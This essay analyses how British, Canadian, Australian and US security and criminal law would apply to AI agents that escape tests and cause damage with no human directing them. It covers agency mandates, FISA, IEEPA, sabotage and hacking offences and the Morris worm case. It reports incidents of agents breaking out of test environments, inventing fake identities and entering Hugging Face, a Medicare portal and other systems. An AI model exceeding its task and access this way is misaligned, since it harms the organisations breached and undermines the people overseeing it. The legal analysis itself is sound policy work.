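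MI5's experience with human proxies supports the objection. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) described six Bulgarians convicted that May of malign activities in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. They wanted money and the thrill of playing spies, but "the orders were Russian". MI5 can treat such work as a state threat even if the proxies care nothing for Russian policy, because the people directing them do. If nobody directed an AI agent, there is no director whose purpose could make the damage count as sabotage.

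The broad reading would also bring back a problem the drafters tried to avoid. If damage or lost data were enough to meet the definition, the security service's remit would cover a careless software update or a badly configured hospital server, along with the people responsible for it.

The objection is the stronger argument when everyone around the agent took reasonable care, but it is weaker when the operator was reckless. If a company knows that its agents have been breaking out of tests and carries on without fixing the problem, there is a human state of mind behind the damage, and the word "sabotage" fits much better. An official who finds no directing human should therefore ask what the operator knew beforehand.

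Recklessness is less useful for espionage, which consists of obtaining information that somebody wants. In one respect, though, espionage describes an AI agent's conduct better than sabotage does. Agents often cause damage as a by-product of their tasks, whereas the Medicare agent sought the data because its task required data, although the incident involved no hostile recipient.

### What MI5 has said about autonomous AI

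MI5's public statements give some idea of how it understands its mandate. In the October 2025 speech, McCallum said the service needed to "scope out" possible risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He raised this last, after terrorism and state threats, and added that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. He described the work as thinking deeply about what defending the country might require in future, and he expected the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and AISI to share it.

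Scoping a risk means working out how large it is and who should deal with it, which implies only a modest claim about MI5's mandate. McCallum must have been satisfied that the work served the protection of national security. That is easy to defend, because the 1989 Act's list of threats is open and protection includes preparing for threats that have not yet arrived. It does not follow that MI5 may investigate a particular company whose AI agent has gone wrong, and McCallum could not extend the agency's statutory mandate in a speech. A general study can rely on published research without intruding on anyone, whereas an investigation gathers information about particular people, and section 2 of the Act limits MI5 to the information it needs for its functions.

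CSIS would have less room to do the same. Under section 12 of its Act, it collects information about activities it has reasonable grounds to suspect of being threats to the security of Canada. A general study of how AI might escape human control does not start with a suspected activity. CSIS could study how hostile states and terrorists use AI, and it would learn a good deal about loss of control in doing so.

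Lord Fairfax of Cameron brought McCallum's warning to the House of Lords in a question for short debate, scheduled for 8 January 2026. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI development safe and controllable. This is a question about AI policy, and the House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate treats it as one. The briefing distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system properly, from active loss of control, in which the system undermines their control. It collects proposals for mandatory testing, incident reporting, liability for cloud providers and a ban on superintelligent AI, none of which would change MI5's threat definition.

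The proposal most relevant to classification came from RAND, an American research organisation that the government had commissioned. RAND wanted governments and developers to agree on a clear definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. An agreed definition would help officials recognise an incident, but would not in itself give a security service authority to respond. The briefing also recorded that experts agreed AI systems could not then undermine human control. By July, agents had broken out of a test environment, although their operators could still shut them down.

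McCallum spoke more strongly in his next annual update, on 13 October 2026. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". The word "actor" is notable because MI5's statute describes threats mainly through actors, but his use of it has no legal effect, since an AI system is still an object in British law. Even if the law did treat AI systems as actors, an official would have to decide whether a clever system with no hostile aim belonged in the same category as spies and terrorists.

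In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which uses experts from AISI and from the national agencies for cyber security and serious crime. Constantin reports that McCallum wants the centre to distinguish real dangers from "bluster" and give the government "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise disagree. A similar body could have helped Australia in September 2026, when officials were unsure how novel the Medicare incident was.

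The new centre is weak evidence that MI5 claims a mandate over undirected agents, because most of what McCallum described was human misuse. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) gives examples including would-be attackers who used AI to improve their reconnaissance, AI-enabled drones and, as the greatest misuse concern, terrorists developing bioweapons. MI5 can work on all of these as terrorism or as the activities of foreign agents. According to Reuters, McCallum also described AI as a risk in itself, and only the centre's work on that risk would need the open list.

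MI5's protective security advice hardly depends on the identity of the attacker. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) notes how much of the 2026 speech concerned resilience, including technological resilience around AI. MI5's National Protective Security Authority already advises organisations on protecting their supply chains, intellectual property and premises. A power company that follows good advice on isolating its control systems is safer from both a Russian hacker and a stray AI research agent, and MI5 does not have to predict which the company will face.

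MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has a less flexible statute. *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, warned at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026 that AI could advance beyond humanity's ability to control it. But under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, MI6's functions concern the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands. It can gather intelligence on the governments and laboratories that build dangerous systems, though it would have more trouble justifying work on an agent that nobody runs any more.

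### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the agent had the same lawful research task but shut down part of the power grid.

In Britain, a regional blackout caused by an AI agent would probably fall within MI5's remit, because it would endanger national security on almost any understanding of the term, and MI5 would not have to call it sabotage. If a foreign company ran the agent, MI5's function of protecting Britain's economic well-being might also apply, because the company's actions can be enough without any hostile intention.

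The extra damage makes little difference in Canada and Australia. Paragraph (c) of the Canadian definition covers serious violence against property, which might describe a wrecked substation, but the violence must serve a political, religious or ideological objective. In Australia, a blackout at an air base would obstruct the Defence Force, but it would count as an attack on the defence system only if it was intended. The dispute about sabotage therefore remains in both countries, because greater damage does not make an accident deliberate. CSIS would have a slightly better case than ASIO because the Canadian definition includes the words "detrimental to the interests of Canada".

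The operator's identity can matter more than the damage. AISI is part of the British state, so if its stray agent had used fake identities to get into an Australian government system, the Australian definition of foreign interference could apply. That definition covers a foreign power's activities if they are clandestine or deceptive and "otherwise detrimental to the interests of Australia", even without a particular purpose. Paragraph (b) of the Canadian definition works in much the same way. If an Australian government laboratory had run the agent and it had got into a British government system, MI5 could point to the activities of agents of a foreign power, meaning the officials who ran the test.

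One could object that a government does not "carry on" what its software does outside the assigned task, or that fake identities are not "deceptive" if no human meant to deceive anyone. Even so, a foreign government's accident fits all three definitions better than a private company's does, though neither operator wanted the harm. Officials should therefore be wary of assuming that a friendly state's involvement makes an incident less of a security matter.

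If the operator is a domestic company, MI5 cannot rely on its economic function, which covers only threats from persons outside the British Islands, and CSIS will struggle to show that the activity was foreign influenced. The position on espionage and sabotage does not change, and neither does MI5's general function of protecting national security.

### Investigating to rule out a foreign state

If the source is unknown, all three agencies have a much better case for getting involved, even in an incident as limited as the Medicare break-in. Foreign intelligence services break into government systems, so an unexplained intrusion into one may well be espionage. The agency can then investigate a possible listed threat without having to decide whether the list also covers accidents.

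MI5 already deals with similar uncertainty after violent attacks. In his 2025 speech, McCallum said it can be hard to tell immediately after an attack whether it was terrorist or state-directed, "and thus a national security matter", or came from a personal grievance or mental disturbance.

The three countries differ in how much suspicion an agency needs, and Canada's test is the most explicit. CSIS must have reasonable grounds to suspect a threat, and it may collect information only as far as is strictly necessary. A skilled intrusion into a sensitive government network would normally be enough. The crude hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada's collection search make a weaker case, because it is hard to see what a foreign state would want there. CSIS might reasonably check whether the same internet addresses had appeared in known state operations before deciding whether to do more.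 In Australia, ASIO's function is to obtain intelligence relevant to security, which includes evidence that a foreign state was not responsible. In Britain, the 1989 Act sets no level of suspicion for opening an inquiry, but MI5 still has to show that it needs the information for one of its functions.

Investigators should first try to establish who wanted the intrusion. They would want the payment, account and prompt records, and would look for links between the operator and a foreign government. At this stage, they would have little reason to study the company's safety culture or read its staff's private messages, unless these were likely to show who wanted it.

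It is harder to say when this justification ends. Tying it to the suspicion that justified the inquiry is more workable than requiring certainty. The agency should stop investigating on this ground once reliable evidence explains the incident and no specific fact still suggests that a state was involved. If the agency could continue until it was certain, it could keep a file open on every AI developer whose agent had ever strayed from its instructions, because nobody can prove that a company doesn't secretly work for a state.

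An operator's admission justifies narrowing the inquiry, but not closing it immediately. If ASIO had been investigating the Medicare intrusion when OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September 2026, it would still have needed to check the company's account against prompts, logs and the server's records. If these matched, the explanation that a foreign state was responsible would have lost most of its support, though it would have become plausible again if the data turned out to have reached a foreign ministry.

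Sometimes no operator comes forward. According to Constantin, OpenAI told British MPs in October 2026 that more incidents might come to light, so an unexplained intrusion may have an innocent operator who has not yet found it in the logs. An agency can keep following real leads. Once those run out, further collection is hard to describe as necessary, even though the case remains unsolved. The agency can keep a record of the technical traces and reopen the inquiry if they appear again.

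Ruling out a foreign state has different consequences in Britain than in Canada and Australia. If the agent had damaged the power grid, MI5 could continue investigating because the damage itself threatened national security. CSIS and ASIO would need evidence of another listed threat, or have to rely on the disputed reading of sabotage. Otherwise they should pass what they have lawfully learned to the police, the cyber security agency or a regulator. An officer would need a new reason within the definition to keep monitoring the company's other tests.

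## Reading United States law on foreign powers and foreign threats

In Britain, Canada and Australia, a foreign link is one of several ways an incident can fall within the security service's mandate. In the United States it is close to a general requirement, although no single clause imposes it. One statute defines counterintelligence, another governs secret surveillance inside the country, and a third lets the President block property and payments in an emergency. Each describes the foreign element differently, so an incident can meet one statute's requirement but not the others'.

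Suppose an AI agent escapes a California company's test and shuts down a hospital network in Ohio, though nobody at the company wanted this. Now suppose an agent on rented servers in Singapore does the same damage, and investigators cannot find out who runs it, or whether anyone does. The table lists the words in each law that keep it from applying to the agent or the people behind it.

| Law | The Californian company's agent | The agent in Singapore |
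|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence definition | "foreign" | "by or on behalf of" |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | "for or on behalf of a foreign power" | "person" |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | "outside the United States" | The threat may qualify, but the main power stops at "property" in which a foreigner has an interest |
| Cyber sanctions order | "foreign person" | "person", although the hosting company is one |
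| Executive Order 14409, on prosecutions | "to illegally access or damage" | "anyone" |

### Counterintelligence and the wider word "intelligence"

Counterintelligence inside the United States is mainly the FBI's job, because Congress denied the CIA internal security functions. The National Security Act of 1947, now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), defines counterintelligence to cover efforts to guard against spying, sabotage, assassination and other hostile intelligence work, but only when those acts are carried out "by or on behalf of" a foreign government, organisation or person. The definition also covers international terrorism.

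American lawyers may never need to argue, as Canadian and Australian lawyers can, about whether sabotage requires a purpose, because the American definition excludes sabotage without a foreign culprit or sponsor. The Californian company is neither foreign nor working for foreigners. In the other case, the servers in Singapore don't bring the activity within the definition, which depends on who conducted it and not on where the machines were. Like its counterparts abroad, the FBI can still investigate to rule out a foreign service, but it loses that basis for counterintelligence work once the evidence shows that nobody was directing the agent.

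The Act defines "foreign intelligence" much more broadly, as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or persons, whether or not they are hostile. The firm that rents out the servers in Singapore is a foreign organisation, and its activities include what it hosts and for whom. An American agency that collects intelligence abroad could therefore seek information about the host even if it had no legal category for the agent.

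The term "national intelligence" is broader still. Since Congress redefined it in 2004, it has covered information gathered inside or outside the country that concerns more than one government agency and involves threats to the United States, its people, property or interests, or "any other matter bearing on" national or homeland security. The definition does not require a foreigner or even a culprit, so it works much like an event-based trigger. A serious attack on hospitals would probably qualify, whoever or whatever caused it.

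But the term "national intelligence" describes information and doesn't authorize anyone to collect it. If the FBI learned about the Californian company's test through a criminal investigation, the bureau's findings could count as national intelligence and go to other agencies, but those agencies would need separate authority to collect more. American officials can therefore truthfully call the Ohio incident a national security matter while having no intelligence power to use against the company responsible.

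### Who can be a target under FISA

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs government wiretaps and searches inside the United States for intelligence purposes. To get an ordinary surveillance order, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe that the target is a "foreign power" or an "agent of a foreign power". "Agent" here normally means a spy or a terrorist and is unrelated to the term "AI agent".

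The U.S. Code lists seven kinds of foreign power, including foreign governments, bodies they direct and control, foreign-based political organisations and international terrorist groups. A private foreign company is not normally on the list, although it would count as a foreign organisation under the counterintelligence definition. If a commercial laboratory in Singapore were running the agent, FISA would usually still require evidence that a government controlled the laboratory.

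The Californian company is certainly a "person" under FISA, whose definition includes corporations, and it is a "United States person" because it is incorporated in the country. A United States person can be an agent of a foreign power only by meeting one of a list of criteria, all of which require acting "knowingly" and most of which also require acting for or on behalf of a foreign power. A company that carelessly let an AI agent escape meets neither condition. Recklessness would help ASIO argue that an incident was sabotage, but it would not help the FBI get a FISA order. FISA also defines "sabotage" by reference to a particular chapter of the federal criminal code, so an accident counts only if it meets the fault element of an offence in that chapter.

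The agent in Singapore could itself be a target only if it counts as a "person", which FISA defines as any individual "or any group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". An AI agent is not an individual or a corporation. "Entity" fits best, because FISA does not define it and in ordinary English it can mean anything that exists.

The argument is weak, though. The neighbouring words all describe people acting together. FISA's definition of a foreign power also includes certain entities "not substantially composed of United States persons", a test that makes little sense for something that contains no people. A later sanctions statute defines "entity" as a partnership, trust, corporation "or other organization". That definition doesn't govern FISA, but it suggests what Congress usually means by the word. Congress last amended FISA's definitions in April 2024, according to the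 amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, and left "person" and "foreign power" unchanged.

Even if a court accepted an AI agent as an entity, it would normally still need a link to a foreign power. The main exception is for a foreign person who engages in the international spread of weapons of mass destruction, who counts as an agent of a foreign power even without working for any state. Congress once made a similar exception for terrorists acting alone, the "lone wolf" clause, but it lapsed in March 2020. Neither exception would cover the Ohio hospital case. FISA's list of weapons includes only explosive, incendiary, chemical, biological and radiological ones, so malicious code would not qualify regardless of how many patients died.

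These limits matter less when investigators monitor the victim's own network. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance excludes most monitoring that one party to the communication has consented to, so the hospital can let investigators watch what the agent sends into and out of its network. FISA becomes an obstacle if they want to read the Californian company's internal messages or search an account at an American cloud provider without consent, and they would then need an ordinary criminal warrant and evidence of a crime.

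FISA has separate rules for targeting foreigners overseas. These do not require the target to be an agent of a foreign power, but they do require it to be a person, and the U.S. Code gives that word the same meaning there. The AI agent still doesn't qualify, but the hosting company in Singapore could be a target if officials expected to obtain foreign intelligence from it. Foreign intelligence includes information about a "foreign territory" that relates to national defence or security, which is useful when the servers' location is the only foreign element officials are sure of.

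### An emergency with a foreign source

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main legal basis for American sanctions, allows the President to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", but the Act does not require a culprit, a purpose or a foreign government.

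The agent in Singapore could meet this test if the harm were grave enough. An attack on one hospital network would probably not suffice, but a series of attacks on hospitals and banks might well. The test is harder to apply if the software came from an American laboratory, because the threat's "source" could mean either the machine from which the agent attacks or the laboratory that built and released it. A President who wanted to act would naturally choose the foreign machine.

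The Californian agent fails the test if it ran on the company's own machines in California. If the company had rented computers in Ireland instead, a substantial part of the source would arguably be abroad. The President's emergency powers would then depend on where a company rented its servers, which has little to do with how dangerous the agent is.

### Software that nobody owns

IEEPA's threat test does not depend on who or what the actor is, but meeting it only gives the President access to a list of powers, most of which depend on a foreign interest. The most important, in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, lets the President block property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". In practice, blocking property means forbidding Americans to deal in it.

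Blocking works by putting pressure on the property's owner. A sanctioned businessman cannot sell his flat in New York or draw on his American bank account, and may change his behaviour to regain the use of them. If nobody owns an agent, blocking it puts nobody under that pressure, and the agent can keep using a server in Singapore regardless of what US law allows Americans to do with the agent.

A federal appeals court ruling is also an obstacle. The Fifth Circuit (2024) held that unchangeable code in a cryptocurrency service was not a foreigner's "property" and that the Treasury could not block it under IEEPA. The law firm BCLP writes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that the reasoning may not apply where someone still controls the software. The Treasury might therefore be able to block an agent that a hidden operator still controls, but not one that its operator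 has abandoned. Investigators may be unable to tell which they are dealing with.

A government lawyer might look for a foreign interest in the model the agent used. If a Chinese laboratory made the model, for example, the laboratory might hold copyright in it. But an order against dealing in the model would affect every American business that used it and would not stop the copy running in Singapore. The laboratory's customers could also point out that IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials" in any format, which might include a published model.

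The agent's suppliers are much better targets than the agent. The hosting company owns its machines, so a foreign national has an interest in them. The President could forbid Americans to pay the company or sell it equipment or services, and could stop bank transfers in which foreigners have an interest. These measures would put real pressure on a host that refused to switch the agent off. A request from the Singapore police would be quicker, though, and would presumably be enough for most hosts.

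IEEPA may be more useful for finding out who is behind the agent. The President can investigate the transactions the statute covers and require any person to produce records about them under oath. If the payments for the servers pass through an American company, that company's records could lead investigators to an operator who is subject to other laws.

The existing cyber sanctions programme can already apply to harm that nobody intended. The January 2025 version of the order (U.S. House of Representatives, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2025) covers activities that originate abroad and "have the purpose of or involve" certain harms, such as damage to computers that support critical infrastructure. The words "or involve" mean that the harm need not be the purpose. The Treasury can also sanction those who provided "goods or services"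 in support of the activity, and this clause does not require that they knew about it. A hosting company or payment firm could therefore be sanctioned without deliberately doing anything wrong.

The programme still has two limits. First, the underlying emergency concerns "malicious" cyber activity, and IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat. A lawyer for the hosting company could argue that an agent pursuing a harmless task is not malicious, so the President would be safer declaring a separate emergency. Second, the programme is limited by nationality. In June 2025, the order *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025) replaced "any person" with "any foreign person". Before then, the Treasury might have been able to sanction an American company whose agent attacked from servers abroad.

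An agent could also rent computers in the United States. An order of January 2021, reproduced in the U.S. Code, directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was aimed at malicious foreign users, but identity checks would also be a sensible obstacle to an agent with no operator, because it would have to pass as a real customer to rent a machine. In the AISI incident, one agent invented several identities, which suggests that some agents would try.

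### What Executive Order 14409 leaves out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Attorney General, under the heading "Protection Against Criminal Actors", to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This includes people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully, if the data is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

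The drafters thought of an AI agent as a tool that a person uses to commit a crime. That fits the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, and a thief who sends an agent to find victims. It doesn't fit the Californian company, which was using AI to run a test, because the word "to" in "utilizes AI to illegally access" implies that illegal access was the user's aim. Nor does it fit the Medicare intrusion, where the agent took the data for a study of medical spending. In the case of the agent in Singapore, there may be no person to prosecute under the word "anyone".

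A prosecutor could still bring a case outside this priority, since the order neither creates nor repeals any offences. But existing law has a similar weakness. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The laws that the order tells prosecutors to enforce include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute.

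The order's provisions on new models also miss much of what went wrong in 2026. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were doing internal work at OpenAI, where a review timed to a model's release could easily come too late. The planned government benchmark also measures a model's cyber capabilities rather than how often it exceeds its instructions, even though a very capable model that stays within its task may be safer than a weaker one that doesn't.

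The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in American policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, towards protecting systems from external threats. It also warns that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers don't take part. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", but it applies only to systems that the national security agencies adopt for their own use.

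The order's defensive measures are better suited to undirected agents because they don't depend on who the attacker is. The order directs agencies to strengthen federal networks, helps bodies such as rural hospitals get security tools, and creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. If the Ohio hospital had received the right patch in time, both agents might have failed to get in.

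### The President's own powers

Some lawyers would say that these statutory definitions matter much less than they seem to. On this view, the Constitution makes the President responsible for defence and foreign affairs, and intelligence agencies can act on that authority without a statute that lists every threat. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in December 1981, organises the agencies and assigns their duties. A President could quickly amend it to mention AI agents, whereas amending the Canadian or Australian definition requires a vote in Parliament.

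This argument is strongest abroad and on the government's own networks. American agencies have long relied on Executive Order 12333 to gather intelligence overseas by methods that FISA does not regulate, so a President would have a good basis for ordering an agency to find out what was running on the servers in Singapore. The President can also tell federal departments to defend their computers against any intruder, as Executive Order 14409 does.

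Executive Order 12333, though, currently has much the same limits as the statutes. Its definitions of foreign intelligence and counterintelligence also refer to foreign powers, organisations and persons, and to international terrorists. A President could remove those words from the order but not from the statutes. Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance as FISA defines it, so a new order could not authorise officials to tap the Californian company's messages on any other basis.

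The President's constitutional powers are also weakest at home. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap people it considers a domestic security threat, but did not decide whether the same rule applies to foreign powers and their agents. Twenty years earlier, the Court had refused to let President Truman seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A President who tried to take over an American company's data centre because its AI agent was dangerous would face the same objection. The courts might not read IEEPA broadly enough to authorise the takeover either. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the statute's power to "regulate" importation did not include tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

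A President can get a company to do a lot without settling these questions. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. An established American developer has many reasons to comply with such a demand, even if it doubts the legal basis. But nobody can make a similar demand of an agent that has no operator.

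Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's main order on AI safety, signed in October 2023, lasted until his successor's first day in office in January 2025. The January 2025 wording of the cyber sanctions lasted less than five months before President Trump narrowed it to foreign persons. An agency that relied on an executive order for its work on undirected agents could lose its authority just as quickly. For the Californian company, the FBI's power to investigate federal crimes is the more durable authority. It requires no foreign link, but it does require evidence that somebody may have committed a federal crime.

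## Testing for espionage, sabotage and hacking offences

Where a security service has no mandate, the police may still have a crime to investigate. To convict someone, a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence. Usually, a person must have done something (the conduct) with a guilty state of mind (the fault element). Many offences also require a result, such as damage, and some require a link to a foreign power. Checking these elements one at a time shows which may be missing when no human directed the harm.

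### Sabotage in Britain

Suppose again that a private American company gives its AI agent a lawful research task and the agent shuts down part of the British power grid. Under section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023*, sabotage has five elements:

1. A person. The agent is not a person in law, but the company and its engineers are.
2. Conduct that results in damage to an asset. "Damage" includes a temporary loss of function and "asset" includes electronic systems, so a short blackout counts. The conduct here is starting the agent.
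3. Intention to cause damage, or recklessness about it. Nobody at the company wanted a blackout, but someone may have seen the risk and unreasonably taken it.
4. A purpose that is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. The person must know this or "ought reasonably to know" it.
5. The foreign power condition, which requires the conduct to be for a foreign power or intended to benefit one.

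The company would probably fail if it argued that the agent's own decisions caused the blackout. Under English criminal law, a free and deliberate act by another person can break the causal link between a defendant and the harm, but an AI agent is not a person.

The purpose requirement is a much better defence. The conduct must have had a prejudicial purpose. This company's purpose was research, and taking a risk with the grid does not amount to acting in order to harm the country. The words "ought reasonably to know" apply only to whether the person should have realised that the purpose was prejudicial, so they do not create a negligence test that would catch a careless developer.

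The foreign power condition also protects the company. Under section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023*, conduct is for a foreign power if, for example, that power instigates, directs or pays for it, even through a chain of companies. The person must also know this or have reason to know it. "Foreign power" covers governments, their agencies and their governing parties, but not private laboratories. Hall warns that the condition does not require contact with a foreign power. A person can meet it merely by intending to benefit one, without having a particular country in mind, but somebody must still have that intention.

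The case is closer if a foreign government's laboratory ran the agent. Its staff would easily meet the condition because they would be working for a foreign power, and recklessness about the damage would be enough. Leaving immunity aside, only the purpose requirement would then keep a badly run test from being an offence that carries life imprisonment.

Two related provisions do not fill the gap left when no person directs an AI agent. Section 18 of the *National Security Act 2023* punishes preparation for sabotage and certain other acts, but only if a person intends those acts to happen. The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which according to the law firm Freshfields passed on 8 July, lets the Home Secretary designate bodies involved in threats from foreign powers. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) explain that acting for a designated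 body is treated in the same way as acting for a foreign power. The Home Secretary could designate a mercenary group or a state-backed company, but a laboratory that was only careless would not qualify.

Espionage does not require damage. Under section 1 of the *National Security Act 2023*, a person commits the offence by obtaining or copying protected information if they have a prejudicial purpose and meet the foreign power condition. If the Medicare agent had copied protected British data for the same study of medical spending, OpenAI would have had neither a prejudicial purpose nor a link to a foreign power.

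### Sabotage in Australia, Canada and the United States

Australia comes closest to punishing a reckless developer as a saboteur. Its Criminal Code has had several sabotage offences since 2018. The widest, in section 82.6, applies if a person's conduct damages public infrastructure and the person is reckless about whether it will prejudice national security. It requires no foreign link or hostile purpose. Recklessness about the damage is also enough under the Code's general rules, because the section sets no separate fault element for it.

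A prosecutor could therefore treat running the agent as the conduct and ask what the company's managers knew when they allowed it. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it without justification. The managers would have to be aware of a risk to national security, and knowing that an agent sometimes cheats in tests is far from enough. A company whose agents had already disrupted a power network would have a much weaker defence. The Medicare intrusion would not meet the legal test because the agent did hardly any damage.

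Canada added an offence of sabotaging essential infrastructure in 2024. It requires no foreign link either, but the person must intend to endanger the country's security or to cause a serious risk to public health or safety. The main American peacetime sabotage offence covers national defence materials, premises and utilities, and requires intent to injure or obstruct national defence. A developer's recklessness would not be enough for either offence, even if the blackout reached an air base.

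### Why hacking law comes closer

Hacking offences require no foreign link, and the reason for the break-in usually doesn't matter. A student who breaks into a government database to research a dissertation commits the same basic offence as a thief who breaks in. OpenAI could not defend the Medicare intrusion just by saying the data was for research. The basic offences also require little or no damage, so they could cover an intrusion that small. The obstacle is intent, because a person must have meant to get in.

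The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites a Justice Department rule that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the conduct, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's security team wrote up the Medicare break-in about eight weeks after it happened, so what the team learned then cannot show what anyone knew in June.

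Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar basic offence. Under section 1, a person must cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, and must know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 looks easier to apply to an agent's acts because it covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Hugging Face incident, notes that "doing an act" in section 3 includes "causing an act to be done", which may cover someone who uses an agent. But the firm reads recklessness as enough only for the resulting harm, and the person must still have knowingly acted against a computer. On that reading, an operator who did not know that the agent was acting against anyone's system would not commit the offence.

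Section 3ZA, which Parliament added to the same Act in 2015, is arguably a national security offence without a foreign power condition. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Recklessness about the damage is again enough. The blackout would meet most elements of the offence, but the person must also know that the act is unauthorised, as before.

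Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, another law firm's analysis, finds the same difficulty with two Australian offences, access to restricted data (section 478.1 of the Criminal Code) and unauthorised modification (section 477.2). Causation is fairly easy to prove, because under the Code a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and a company that starts an agent probably meets that test. It is much harder to prove that anyone intended the access or knew it was unauthorised.

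Sometimes a human intends a break-in but is wrong about the target. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had compromised three organisations from a partner's test environment. Sparke Helmore says the evaluation prompt relied on a misunderstanding about internet access. If a tester tells an agent to break into a system that the tester believes is a dummy, the tester intends the access but does not know it is unauthorised, so the charge still fails, but for lack of knowledge.

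| Offence | Main mental requirement | Foreign link needed? |
|---|---|---|
| UK sabotage | A purpose prejudicial to the UK, and intent or recklessness about the damage | Yes |
| Australian sabotage, widest form | Recklessness about the damage and about national security | No |
| Canadian infrastructure sabotage | Intent to endanger national security or cause a serious public risk | No |
| US national defence sabotage | Intent to injure or obstruct national defence | No |
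| US computer access | Intentional access without authorisation | No |
| UK computer access | Intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | No |
| Australian computer access | Intent to cause access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | No |

### United States v. Morris

Long before AI agents existed, American courts dealt with a program that went beyond its author's plan. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science doctoral student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how weak computer network security was. It got into machines by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using a feature that let trusted computers connect without a password, and guessing passwords.

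Morris wanted the worm to spread without attracting attention. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally moved on if the computer reported one. But administrators could have protected their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine for an existing copy. Copies piled up until computers crashed or stopped responding at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm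 cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA. The clause then in force punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and, by doing so, damaged information or prevented authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000. The court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

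Morris appealed, arguing that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in 1991. Congress had stated the mental requirement twice in the 1984 version of the statute, once for the access and again for what followed, but only once in the 1986 clause, before "accesses". The government therefore had to prove that Morris intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

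Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too, because he had used the two flawed programs for something other than their intended function and had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

The decision is very useful to prosecutors when someone sends an AI agent to break into computers. Morris did not pick the individual machines, but he was still guilty of accessing them. Likewise, a hacker who lets an agent choose the victims is still liable, even if the agent does more damage than planned. Congress has since rewritten the clause, but one current version still requires only that the access was intentional, with no need to prove fault for the damage.

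*Morris* is much less useful when the author did not intend the access either. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and it did so too often. OpenAI had set its agents to attack targets in a closed test and had not planned for them to break into Hugging Face. The intention must be to enter without authorisation, so it would not be enough for a prosecutor to argue that OpenAI intended an attack and the agents hit the wrong target. A locksmith who builds a machine to pick practice locks does not intend a burglary if the machine opens a neighbour's door. The Medicare agent's case is even less like *Morris*, because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything.

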